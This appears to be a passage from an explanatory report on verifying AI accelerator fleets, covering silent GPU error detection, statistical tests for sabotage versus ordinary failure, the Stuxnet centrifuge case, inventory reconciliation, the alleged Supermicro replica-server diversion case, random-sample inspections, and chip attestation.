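ByteDance limits the extra computation by repeating work only after something looks suspicious. Its system, which Zheng and colleagues describe, then splits the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. At several points it reduces each half's results to a short code and compares the codes, which adds about 3% to the running time. A mismatch narrows the fault to a group of GPUs. The operator resumes training without that group, then compares the removed group's calculations with a healthy group's, layer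 by layer, to find the faulty GPU. The system had handled 40 incidents by the time they published.

This method depends on someone noticing a problem first. Lei and colleagues instead check continuously, partly with checksums. When a GPU multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, the row totals of the result should equal A multiplied by the row totals of B. In the low-precision arithmetic of modern training, rounding can also make the totals differ, and Ma and colleagues found that checksums could not reliably detect the errors on their faulty nodes. Lei and colleagues therefore calculate the totals more precisely and treat a mismatch only as a possible error. The GPU repeats the suspect calculation when idle, and the system compares the two results bit by bit.

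In 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and it slowed training by 0.86%. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate of one every week or two while it trained Gemini. Once the system was in place, other methods found only one further case. That is encouraging, but those methods also miss many faults, so the system may have missed more.

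Monitoring the training signal takes less computation. Altenbernd and colleagues flag any step in which the parameters change much more abruptly than usual, then recompute that step. This added about 1% to the running time and restored models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to normal quality. However, they switched off the simulated fault during the recomputation. A real defect could produce the same wrong answer twice, so it is safer to recompute on a different accelerator. Monitoring the parameters also misses errors too small to cause a jump. Xia and colleagues address part of this gap by always computing the queries and keys twice, and their full system adds 1.65–6.76% to the running time.

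### What a test result leaves open

These tests give an investigator the time, the machine and the kind of fault, but establishing the cause requires other evidence. A chip slows down at 77°C whether a fan wore out, dust blocked the air or someone changed the cooling settings.

Software cannot test a machine that is switched off. The machine sends no heartbeat and runs no job, just like one that has burnt out or been removed from the building. Its last telemetry shows only its condition at that moment. To learn more, someone has to supply power and cooling and run a test. If the node doesn't start, the fault may be in its power supply, so the tester may have to move the accelerators to a working node before concluding that they are dead.

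A wrong test result that recurs on one accelerator and never on others is good evidence of a defect, but a correct result shows only that the accelerator did that calculation correctly at that time. An inspection report should therefore record which test the accelerator passed, how long the test ran and under what load.

### Readings from outside the machine

Most of the evidence so far comes from the node itself or from the operator's own software, so a broken sensor, an intruder or a dishonest operator could make it false.

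Comparing one reading with another catches some of these errors. Liu and colleagues found nodes that reported normal utilisation and clock speed but drew 10–15% less power than average and did less useful work. But the power reading was also part of the telemetry, so an intruder who could alter one reading might alter both.

A separate power meter is harder to fool in this way, especially if the building operator runs it and it isn't connected to the cluster's network. Suppose 100 nodes should each draw 10 kilowatts during a steady training job, but the readings from their rack meters add up to 900 kilowatts instead of 1,000. Ten nodes may be off, or all 100 may be running below normal. The total doesn't distinguish between these cases, but it shows that a report of 100 nodes at full power is wrong.

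Metering also helps catch the opposite error, a working accelerator recorded as dead. A rack of supposedly dead machines that draws tens of kilowatts should be investigated. But power use proves only that equipment is running, and a node can draw a lot of power while producing wrong answers.

A tenant can partly check whether it is getting the accelerators it pays for by measuring throughput. It runs a job of known size, times it on its own clock and checks the output against a known answer. If the job divides evenly and takes 10 hours on 1,000 accelerators, it should take about 12.5 hours on 800 of the same kind. A tenant that pays for 1,000 and waits 12.5 hours has good reason to investigate, although slow nodes or a congested network could cause the same delay. The job has to use all 1,000 at once, because a series of smaller jobs could all run on the same working machines. A good result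 shows that the capacity exists somewhere, but the tenant needs attestation to know which chips ran the job.

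## Telling sabotage from ordinary failure

A test can show that one machine is broken, but if a saboteur destroys a few accelerators a week in a large fleet, the damage may be visible only in failure counts for the whole fleet. Those counts can show that more machines are failing than usual. To find out why, investigators have to compare the failed machines with healthy ones and open up the parts.

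### Testing for an excess

Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators and normally replaces 5% of them a year, which is within the range of published baseline rates. That is about 96 a week. If failures are independent, the weekly count varies by chance following a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, or about 9.8 here. In roughly two weeks out of three, the operator will replace between 86 and 106 accelerators.

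Now suppose a saboteur destroys ten more every week. A week with 106 replacements looks ordinary. Over time, however, the excess grows in proportion to the number of weeks, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. After t weeks the excess, measured in standard deviations, is

10t / √(96t) ≈ 1.02√t.

Three standard deviations is a common threshold for starting an investigation, because chance alone exceeds it only about once in 740 tests. The excess reaches that level in about nine weeks on average, after some 90 accelerators have been lost. For a 90% chance of crossing the threshold, the operator needs about 18 weeks of data. An excess of twenty a week would reach the threshold in a quarter of the time.

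Grouping the machines can make the test much faster. If all ten extra losses fall in one group of 5,000 accelerators, such as a single production batch, the operator expects only 4.8 ordinary failures a week there, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Ten more would exceed that by 4.6 standard deviations in the first week. Under the Poisson distribution, the odds of 15 or more failures occurring by chance are about one in 6,700, which is strong evidence against chance. The bell curve would put the odds at about one in half a million, but it is inaccurate for counts this small.

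Pooling failure counts helps when several operators are under attack at once. If four operators of this size each lose ten extra accelerators a week, their combined excess is 40 a week on top of a normal 385, and it passes three standard deviations in the third week instead of the ninth. They could share the counts through an industry warning centre without revealing anything about their customers. But if only one of the four is under attack, the others' ordinary failures make its excess harder to detect, and the pooled count takes 35 weeks to pass the same threshold. Each operator should therefore keep testing its own count as well.

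These calculations assume that the operator knows its baseline failure rate exactly. If the true rate is 5.5% instead of 5%, the fleet will produce nearly ten more failures a week than expected, even without sabotage. Waiting for more data doesn't help, because the excess failures from this error accumulate as fast as those from sabotage would. A high total is stronger evidence of sabotage if the same operator's count was steady before and then rose on a particular date.

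### Failures that come in clusters

Real failures are often not independent. *Failure Data Analysis of HPC Systems* (2013) describes an outage log from a large computing system in which 501 nodes failed on one day, which would practically never happen if failures were independent. In another week, the whole system went down for maintenance, some machines then halted with hardware trouble, and all of them had to go offline again the next day.

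When failures come in groups, the weekly count varies more. If accelerators always failed in groups of four, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) would be four times as large, and the test would take four times as long. An operator can measure the effect by dividing the variance of its weekly counts in a quiet period by their average, which gives about 1 if failures are independent. The table shows the week in which the excess passes three standard deviations.

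| Variance divided by average | Whole fleet | One group of 5,000 | Four operators pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9th | 1st | 3rd |
| 2 | 18th | 1st | 5th |
| 4 | 35th | 2nd | 9th |
| 8 | 70th | 4th | 18th |

The last row describes a fleet whose staff always replace all eight accelerators in a node together. The pooled figures also rely on the assumption that the four operators' clusters are unrelated. If all four received hardware from the same bad batch, their counts would rise together without any sabotage, and pooling would help them less.

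One remedy is to count each cluster of failures as a single event, as the 2013 paper does with failures on consecutive days. *SSH-Net* (2026), which predicts when GPUs will fail, handles a related problem by using only each GPU's first failure, since that failure may trigger later ones. But grouping failures would also count the deliberate destruction of 200 accelerators in one night as one event, so the operator needs a count of individual failures too.

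### False alarms from testing many groups

Dividing the fleet into small groups reveals local trouble quickly, but each group adds another chance of a false alarm. If the operator divides its fleet into 20 groups of 5,000, a group passes three standard deviations above its average when it has 12 failures in a week. Each group does so by chance in about 0.4% of weeks, so the operator can expect about four false alarms a year across all 20. If it also divides the fleet by firmware version, hall, cooling loop and maintenance team, with 20 groups each time, it can expect about 21 a year in total.

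A stricter threshold of 15 failures would cut the number from 21 a year to less than one, but it would also slow detection. A group losing ten extra accelerators a week would have about a 50% chance of reaching 15 in any one week, and a nearly 90% chance of reaching it at least once in three weeks.

Another safeguard is to test the first alarm on new data. A group that looked bad only by chance will probably look normal the following week, but a real problem will probably persist. The operator should choose the groups before looking at the failures, because anyone who searches 40 dead accelerators for something they have in common will find something.

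### Preserving logs and parts

Ordinary repair can destroy evidence. A reset can clear an error record, a firmware update can overwrite the version that was running, and the manufacturer may scrap a returned part. When a group fails the test, the operator should first copy the logs to storage that its usual administrators cannot alter. The logs include telemetry, firmware versions, remote commands, door-badge records and repair tickets. Staff should then label the failed parts with their serial numbers and positions, lock them up, and record everyone who handles them.

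The operator of a fleet that replaces 96 accelerators a week cannot keep every failed one. A reasonable compromise is to keep all the failed accelerators from the suspicious group, a random sample of failed ones from elsewhere, and a few working ones from both. An examiner who finds a mark on a failed chip needs the working ones to check whether they have it too.

### Comparing the failed machines with the healthy ones

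The investigator next looks for what the failed machines share and the healthy ones lack. The main candidates are production batch, firmware version, location, last maintenance visit and time of failure.

*Fast Dimensional Analysis for Root Cause Investigation in a Large-Scale Service Environment* (2019) describes such a search. Some servers did not restart properly, and experienced engineers needed hours to trace the fault to a combination of one component's firmware version, that component's model and the server model. Any one of the three alone would have been misleading. The researchers later automated the search by comparing about 20 attributes of the failed and healthy servers. The software found the right combination, but another (storage interface, component model and processor model) fitted the data equally well. Someone then has to test which combination is responsible, for instance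 by changing only the firmware on a few machines.

The location of failures also needs careful interpretation, because ordinary failure rates can vary with a GPU's position. The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran on 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019 and used more than 30,000, including replacements. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory installed before 2016. Of these, 1,127 failed by losing their connection to the server and 3,093 through memory errors. GPUs in the top third of a cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, and failure rates varied from cabinet to cabinet.

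Min and colleagues saw the pattern across the floor more clearly when they numbered the columns of cabinets by network connection instead of physical location. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) explains that both kinds of position matter because the scheduler determines where jobs generate heat, while how that heat leaves depends on physical space. An investigator with only a floor plan might have missed the pattern's connection to the network.

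Min and colleagues excluded GPUs installed from 2016 onwards, partly because these failed through different mechanisms and combining them with the older GPUs would have been misleading. Even among the older GPUs, memory failures had two peaks, which suggested two causes, but the researchers could not identify either from the data.

### Looking for an innocent common cause

The investigator should then check the power, cooling, network, updates and recent repairs that the failed machines had in common, which is quicker than investigating people. *BSODiag* (2025), a study of Alibaba's cloud, found that 78.4% of outages affecting batches of servers were caused mainly by network failures and another 14.8% by data-centre failures. An operator should therefore restore the network and power before counting any machine as destroyed.

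Titan's GPUs began failing in 2016 because silver sulphide was corroding a resistor on the circuit board, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The failures correlated strongly with heat and were more likely in machines further from the cool air. Before anyone found the corrosion, the evidence would have been consistent with sabotage, because machines that had run for years were failing in unusual numbers, and more often in some places than in others. The test for excess failures would have correctly raised an alarm, even though nobody had attacked the machines.

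*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that Titan went through three rounds of rework during its life, two of them on the GPUs' mechanical assembly. After any such rework, an investigator can compare its date and the list of machines serviced with the failures. The comparison may reveal careless work, a poor replacement part or an opportunity for tampering.

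### Examining the parts

Laboratory examination can show how a part failed, which is often the best way to choose between explanations that fit the statistics equally well. Corrosion of one type of resistor across hundreds of boards is hard to attribute to a saboteur. Physical damage that normal use could not cause would suggest sabotage.

The examiner should receive the suspicious parts mixed with the other samples, without being told which is which. The manufacturer knows the chip best but may prefer not to find a defect it would have to pay for, so an independent laboratory should also test some of the parts. Often the examination will establish only that a chip overheated, and the investigator then has to return to the cooling records.

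### What the patterns suggest

| Pattern | Most likely explanation | Why it is not proof |
|---|---|---|
| Failures follow one production batch across several sites | Manufacturing defect | Someone may have tampered with the batch before delivery |
| Failures start soon after a firmware release, only on machines that received it | Faulty update | A malicious update would look the same |
| Failures follow heat, height in the cabinet or one cooling loop | Environmental fault | Someone may have changed the cooling settings |
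| Failures follow one technician's visits across batches and halls | Deliberate act | The technician may be careless, or may get the machines that are already failing |
| Failures stop when the operator disables an account | Deliberate act | The workload or the weather may have changed in the same week |
| Logs are missing for just the machines that failed | Deliberate act | A dying machine may not manage to send its last readings |

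Sabotage is rare compared with defects and heat damage, so one suspicious pattern seldom makes it the most likely explanation. As an invented example, suppose that sabotage causes one in every 1,000 unexplained excesses of hardware failures, and that a certain pattern is 50 times as likely under sabotage as under an innocent cause. Seeing the pattern raises the odds of sabotage from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of about 5%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to about 71%. But two pieces of evidence are often less independent than they seem. For example, damaged machines and missing logs might both come from one careless technician.

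### Stating a confidence level

Investigators can be sure that something is wrong without knowing what it is, so their report should give separate confidence levels for whether there were more failures than expected, whether the failures had a shared cause, whether somebody caused them deliberately, and who did it. Ratings of "high", "moderate" and "low" are enough if the report also gives the evidence for each judgement and the new findings that would change it. A single verdict of "probable sabotage" can lead readers to think that the investigators know who was responsible or have ruled out a defect.

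### The centrifuges at Natanz

The best-documented hidden destruction of equipment took place at a uranium enrichment plant near Natanz in Iran. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes. They were connected in cascades of 164, and 18 cascades made a module. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspected the plant, estimated that up to 10% of the centrifuges failed each year even without sabotage.

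Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant in late 2009 or early 2010, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a report from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed at its peak in November 2009. The report's figures for the first two modules, taken from the IAEA's quarterly reports, show where the problems occurred.

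| Date | First module: cascades enriching | Second module: enriching | Second module: under vacuum, not enriching | Second module: disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 17 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 18 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, about 80% more than the estimated number that broke, so counting every disconnected machine as destroyed would have overstated the loss.

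Much of the other evidence came from cameras that the IAEA had installed at every entrance to the plant to guard against nuclear cheating. Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* reports that the cameras recorded workers carrying out many crates of broken equipment over about six months. Inspectors later looked at each item. Two European diplomats who had seen the agency's files put the number of machines removed at 900 to 1,000. The cameras also recorded hundreds of new centrifuges arriving.

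At a failure rate of 10% a year, a plant with 8,692 centrifuges would lose about 435 in six months, with a standard deviation of 21 if they failed independently. Losing 900 to 1,000 would be more than 20 standard deviations above the expected number. But a crashing centrifuge can destroy others in its cascade. In the extreme case where every failure destroyed a whole cascade, the standard deviation would be about 270, and 1,000 losses would be only two standard deviations above the expected number. The count alone therefore could not rule out a few large accidents.

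The inspectors who examined the machines could not tell why they had failed. Iran said the machines had stood idle for several months and needed refurbishing. Albright and colleagues considered whether the second module had been badly made or assembled. They thought it possible but unusual for a second module to be worse than the first, and a manufacturing fault would not explain why the machines had taken so long to fail.

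### How long the cause stayed unknown

According to Zetter's *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, inspectors noticed in January 2010 that centrifuges in Iran were failing at an unprecedented rate. They did not know why, and apparently neither did Iran's technicians. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium had already fallen by 984 between June and November 2009. Five months after the inspectors noticed the failures, a security company in Belarus investigated Iranian computers that kept crashing and found the malicious software now known as Stuxnet on one of them.

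At first nobody had reason to connect the crashing computers with the broken centrifuges. Press reports of a cyberattack apparently aimed at Iran appeared in September 2010 (Congressional Research Service, *The Stuxnet Computer Worm*, 2010). On 23 November, *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) still called a halt in enrichment at the plant "mysterious". Within a week, Iran's president acknowledged that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". In December, about 11 months after the inspectors had noticed the failures, an assessment by Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" for the damage to the second module and listed open questions.

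An earlier phase of the attack was apparently active by late 2007, but researchers established its existence only in February 2013, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Up to 20% of the centrifuges crashed during the plant's first period of operation, far more than Iran expected. The institute thought sabotage could have contributed to the crashes, but that incompetent operation could also explain all of them. Because the plant was new, Iran had no record from before the attack to compare the crash rate with.

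Whether Stuxnet did serious harm is still disputed. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". Her main argument, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, is that IAEA data show the plant's performance rising every year, including the period of the supposed damage. Production did rise, but that is stronger evidence that the programme was not set back than that centrifuges were not destroyed. Managers replaced broken machines as fast as they could, and one diplomat told Warrick that they were determined to show no drop in production. Production can also rise while the machines do worse. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that output grew over the following year but that Iran needed disproportionately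 more centrifuges to achieve it.

According to Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*, the German security researcher Ralph Langner thought the Stuxnet attackers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make Iran's engineers feel that they did not understand their own equipment. He thought the attackers had never intended to wreck the plant.

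Even an attack that everyone notices can be hard to assess. When an explosion blacked out Natanz in April 2021, officials and news reports gave conflicting accounts of the cause, the damage and how quickly Iran could recover, according to The Intercept (2021).

### How far the comparison with accelerators holds

An AI cluster shares the features that made sabotage at the Natanz plant hard to recognise. Both have thousands of similar machines that fail regularly, staff who replace them quickly, and control systems that can affect many machines at once. In both, steady output can hide a rise in machine losses. The monitoring system at Natanz also gave operators no warning, so normal-looking telemetry would not rule out sabotage of a cluster.

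Operators of accelerators would have several advantages over Iran in investigating unexplained failures. A company that buys from Nvidia can ask Nvidia and other customers whether the same hardware is failing elsewhere, which Iran could not do because it was building its centrifuges under sanctions. Accelerators also have serial numbers, error codes and job histories that allow investigators to compare individual machines. One dead accelerator does not normally damage its neighbours, so a sudden excess of failures is harder to attribute to a few accidents.

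Stuxnet is good evidence that a saboteur can hide damage among ordinary failures for months or years, but it provides almost no evidence about how easily anyone could destroy accelerators remotely. It exploited centrifuges, which spin at very high speed and can break apart, and accelerators have no such moving parts.

Natanz was also under unusually close observation by an outside agency, which filmed every entrance, inspected what came out and published figures for each module four times a year. In a commercial data centre, the contractor who removes a broken accelerator may be the only person who records that it left.

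## Checking that the recorded hardware is present and real

A contractor's note that a broken accelerator has left the building is weak evidence until someone compares it with records kept by someone else. Inventory reconciliation makes this comparison for a whole site. The inspector uses the paperwork to work out which machines should be there, then checks on site whether they are present and working.

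### Following a machine through the paperwork

The inspector reconciles the records by serial number. The list must include serial numbers for both servers and accelerators, because technicians move accelerators between servers during repairs. At each stage of a machine's life, the inspector compares the operator's record with another party's record.

| Stage | Operator's record | Record from another party |
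|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Order and invoice | Manufacturer's list of the serial numbers it sold |
| Delivery | Warehouse receipt | Carrier's tracking data and bill of lading |
| Installation | Rack position and date | Building operator's power readings for the rack |
| Transfer | Release from the old site | Receipt at the new one |
| Repair | Ticket with the old and new serial numbers | Manufacturer's record of the returned part |
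| Disposal | Entry that closes the machine's file | Destruction certificate, signed by someone who watched |

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) discuss US export controls that require certain accelerators to stay in approved places. They recommend comparing shipping papers, such as the bill of lading, which describes a shipment's contents and the parties to it, with the export licence application and the warehouse's inventory logs. They propose tracing only a random sample of chips, because many reach customers through distributors and small, scattered resellers. They rate document checks alone "low" for effectiveness, since people can forge documents.

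Once the records match, the expected stock is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a site starts the year with 10,000 accelerators and receives 2,000 more. It transfers 150 to another site, sends 300 away for repair, gets 240 back (some of them replacements) and disposes of 90. The number that should be on site is

10,000 + 2,000 − 150 − 300 + 240 − 90 = 11,700.

If the inspector counts 11,692, eight are missing, which might be a single node. A count of exactly 11,700 would not prove that every recorded machine is present, because an unrecorded machine can offset a missing one. The inspector therefore has to look for each listed serial number on the floor, which finds missing machines, and check each serial number on the floor against the list, which finds machines that are unrecorded or listed as dead.

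Governments often lack a current list of the hardware at a site. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, has figures for cumulative shipments but not for what is on site today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only certain pre-approved foreign data centres must keep them and report twice a year.

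### Evidence against each false record

Each of the four false records needs a different kind of evidence to contradict it.

| False record | Independent evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A dead accelerator listed as working | It fails a test under power, or a tenant measures less computing than it pays for |
| A working accelerator listed as dead | It answers a query or finishes a job after the recorded date of death |
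| Deliberate damage listed as wear | A laboratory finds damage that normal use could not cause, or badge and command logs match the failures |
| An absent machine listed as present | The operator cannot produce it when the inspector asks, or its serial number turns up elsewhere |

Much of this reconciliation depends on comparing dates. If a repair ticket lists an accelerator as dead on 3 March but the scheduler shows it finishing a job on 10 March, one of the two records is wrong, and the inspector knows which machine to look for. Reconciliation helps least with the third row, because it can show only that a failed part still exists and who has handled it.

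### The replicas in the warehouse

A criminal case in New York shows why an inspector should also switch machines on. On 19 March 2026 a federal court unsealed an indictment of three men connected with an American server maker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they conspired to send servers containing restricted accelerators to China without a licence. The release does not name the firm, but Fortune (2026) identified one of the accused, Yih-Shyan Liaw, as a co-founder of Supermicro. The others are Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the manufacturer's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Supermicro is not a defendant.

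Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as though for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and the group allegedly forwarded many of them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The manufacturer audited the buyer that August. Prosecutors say the defendants had by then replaced the real servers with thousands of non-working replicas. Some of these replicas allegedly reappeared in a rented warehouse for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas and their labels beforehand, and the department published images from the footage.

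Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Three match the charges announced in March, and the fourth is conspiracy to obstruct justice. The indictment also accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce officer during an inspection. He pleaded under an agreement with prosecutors and awaits sentencing in September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November 2026. Chang is a fugitive. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reported that the allegations had still not been established in court and that Singapore was investigating possible false declarations in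 server purchases.

Sun pleaded guilty to his own offences. His plea doesn't prove anything against Liaw or Chang, who are presumed innocent, or establish every detail of the department's account. Prosecutors also describe the display for the Commerce inspection as an attempt, so the case doesn't show how often replicas deceive people.

Whatever the court decides about the other two men, an inspector who counted boxes and read serial numbers in that warehouse could have matched every entry on the list without seeing one working server. Labels that somebody has stuck on equipment don't prove what the equipment is, and shipping descriptions have the same weakness. In an earlier case, a Houston-area man pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million worth of Nvidia accelerators, which prosecutors said were to be shipped as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers", according to KEDT's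 *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

The cameras were useful because they recorded the days before the inspection, which an inspector does not see. A buyer or government can get the same advantage by requiring continuous footage from the storage area and choosing at random which hours to watch.

### How many machines to inspect

Testing every machine at a large site is rarely practical, so the inspector takes a random sample. Suppose that D of the N machines on the list are false (missing, dead or replicas) and that the inspector recognises any false machine that comes up. The chance that the first machine is genuine is (N − D)/N. If it is, the chance that the second is genuine too is (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions for all n machines in the sample gives the chance of finding nothing wrong. When the sample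 is a small part of the fleet, the result is close to

(1 − D/N)^n.

In a fleet of 100,000 machines, a 95% chance of finding at least one false machine requires the following sample sizes.

| False machines | Share of the fleet | Machines to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 298 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,950 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 |

Dividing 3 by the false share gives a quick approximation of the sample size, which is 300 for the first row. This is too high when false machines are very rare, because the sample is then a large part of the fleet, leaving fewer unchecked machines that could be false.

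The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the fleet if the share of false records stays the same. If 1% of the records are false, an auditor needs a sample of 294 for a fleet of 10,000, almost as many as for a fleet ten times larger. An auditor who always tests one in a thousand will therefore learn very little about a small operator.

A clean sample does not prove that every machine is real. An inspector who tests 298 machines has only a 26% chance of finding a false one if there are 100, and a 3% chance if there are ten. The inspection report should state how many false machines the sample was large enough to detect.

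The calculation also goes wrong if the inspector saves time by testing whole nodes. Opening 38 nodes and testing all eight accelerators in each gives a sample of 304. But if the 1,000 false accelerators fill 125 complete nodes, each node is either entirely genuine or entirely false, so the inspector has made only 38 independent checks and has about a 32% chance of finding a false accelerator. Testing one accelerator from each of about 300 randomly chosen nodes avoids the problem.

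So far the inspector has recognised every false machine. If the test recognises one only with probability d, the chance of finding nothing becomes approximately

(1 − d × D/N)^n.

With 1,000 false machines, a test that recognises half of them needs a sample of about 600, and one that recognises a tenth needs about 3,000. If the false machines are replicas with correct labels and the inspector only reads labels, d is zero. The chance of finding nothing is then 1 even if the inspector reads all 100,000 labels, so powering up 298 machines would be a far better check.

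### Who chooses, and what happens next

The formulas apply only if every machine on the list is equally likely to be selected. If the operator leads the inspector to a convenient row of racks, the results apply only to that row. In a sound procedure, the operator first hands over the complete list, which may not be changed afterward. The inspector then draws serial numbers with a random-number generator that the operator does not control, and names each machine shortly before going to it.

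Some of the chosen machines will be unavailable for good reasons, such as repair. The inspector should not accept substitutes for them, because d falls towards zero if someone can remove a false machine from the sample by calling it unavailable. An unavailable machine should stay on the inspector's list as unresolved until the operator produces it or the repair firm confirms that it has the machine.

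Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of the company's representatives against names submitted in advance, examine labels for signs of tampering and confirm that equipment operates. Testing a server in a warehouse requires bringing power and cooling to it or taking it to a test bench. The inspector can then read the serial numbers electronically from the chips and run a calculation with a known answer, which a hollow replica would fail immediately. Passing is much better evidence that the server is present than that it works properly, because short tests miss many faults.

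A two-hour test on 298 nodes uses about 600 node-hours. A site with 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 nodes has 300,000 node-hours a day, so the test uses about 0.2% of a day's capacity. Looking for ten false accelerators would involve far more nodes, because it requires testing 25,900 randomly chosen accelerators, which would be spread over about 90% of the nodes.

### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of policing AI hardware through random chip inspections. Shavit wanted governments to be able to check that nobody had trained a forbidden model, and took the IAEA's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Each accelerator would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in its memory. Inspectors would later examine randomly chosen chips. They would first confirm that each chip's serial number was the one requested, which would also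 show that the owner had not secretly resold it. They would then read the saved fingerprints and look for physical tampering.

Shavit's sampling formula has the same form as the one above, but the "false" machines are those that took part in the forbidden training, and d is the chance that such a machine saved at least one fingerprint. If a machine saves one every ten days on average, d is about 95% over 30 days. A training run the size of PaLM, a Google language model, would occupy nearly 1,000 H100s for 30 days. To have a 90% chance of catching it in a fleet of 100,000, the inspector would need to examine about 245 accelerators a month, or 2,980 a year.

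The sample has to come from a complete list, so Shavit also proposed a directory of who owns each chip. It would start at the factories, fewer than two dozen of which could make suitable chips in 2023. Whoever held a chip would be responsible if it vanished before the next holder received it, and the directory would record every resale and damaged chip. An owner who reported many chips destroyed beyond recognition could expect an investigation, because a false report would remove working chips from the list.

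Shavit acknowledged that owners had already bought hundreds of thousands of accelerators without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them. The fingerprint scheme also depends on reliable methods of checking a training history, which did not yet exist. The lack of such methods matters little for establishing whether hardware is present, because matching serial numbers and looking for tampering do not require knowing what the chip has been computing.

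Later work has moved towards these simpler parts. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to ensure that none leave. This requires less new technology but is much harder to negotiate, since a government has to admit foreign inspectors. The warehouse case also requires some of the counted machines to run.

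### Which device is answering

Attestation lets an inspector check a running accelerator without visiting it. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip returns it with a description of its firmware, signed with the secret key. If the signature matches the public key, the inspector knows which device signed. The random number shows that the answer is not a copy of an old one.

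Nvidia offers a service of this kind for two recent generations of its data-centre accelerators, Hopper and Blackwell. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for controlling chips through mobile-phone networks, the service confirms the state of the firmware but not the chip's location. It also does not test whether the accelerator calculates correctly, so the inspector needs both a valid signature and a correct result on a calculation whose answer is known.

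Scher and Thiergart consider protecting a chip's secret key the central security problem for remote checks, because a key that has left its chip no longer identifies that chip. Shavit also doubted that attestation alone could constrain a well-resourced owner with unlimited physical access to the chips, and proposed inspections partly for that reason. Most physical tampering would leave damage that an examiner could see.

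Attestation can still make physical inspections far more efficient. Querying a machine takes almost no effort, so the inspector can query every accelerator on the list and concentrate on those that don't respond. Suppose that 97,000 of the 100,000 respond, and that all the false machines are among the other 3,000. If 1,000 are false, a random sample of eight from the 3,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whereas sampling from the whole fleet would require 298. If only ten are false, the required sample falls from 25,900 to 776. A small sample of the machines that did respond is still worth testing, in case a signature came from something other than the listed accelerator.

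A machine that isn't responding may just be in storage, as the servers in the warehouse case supposedly were, so stored equipment is the first thing to power on and test.

Users of some accelerators, particularly rented ones, have no access to an attestation service. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a substitute that identifies a particular chip by small differences in the response times of its internal processing units. According to the paper, the guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one and depends on a cooperative host, since whoever controls the machine can refuse the test or disable it. A refusal would give the inspector a reason to visit, though it would not show that the accelerator was missing.

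### Where the device is

An accelerator can be genuine and working but thousands of kilometres from its recorded site. The usual remote check measures how long it takes to reply to a trusted server. At the speed of light in glass fibre, a reply that returns after 5 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delay could explain it. The trusted servers therefore have to be fairly near the declared site.

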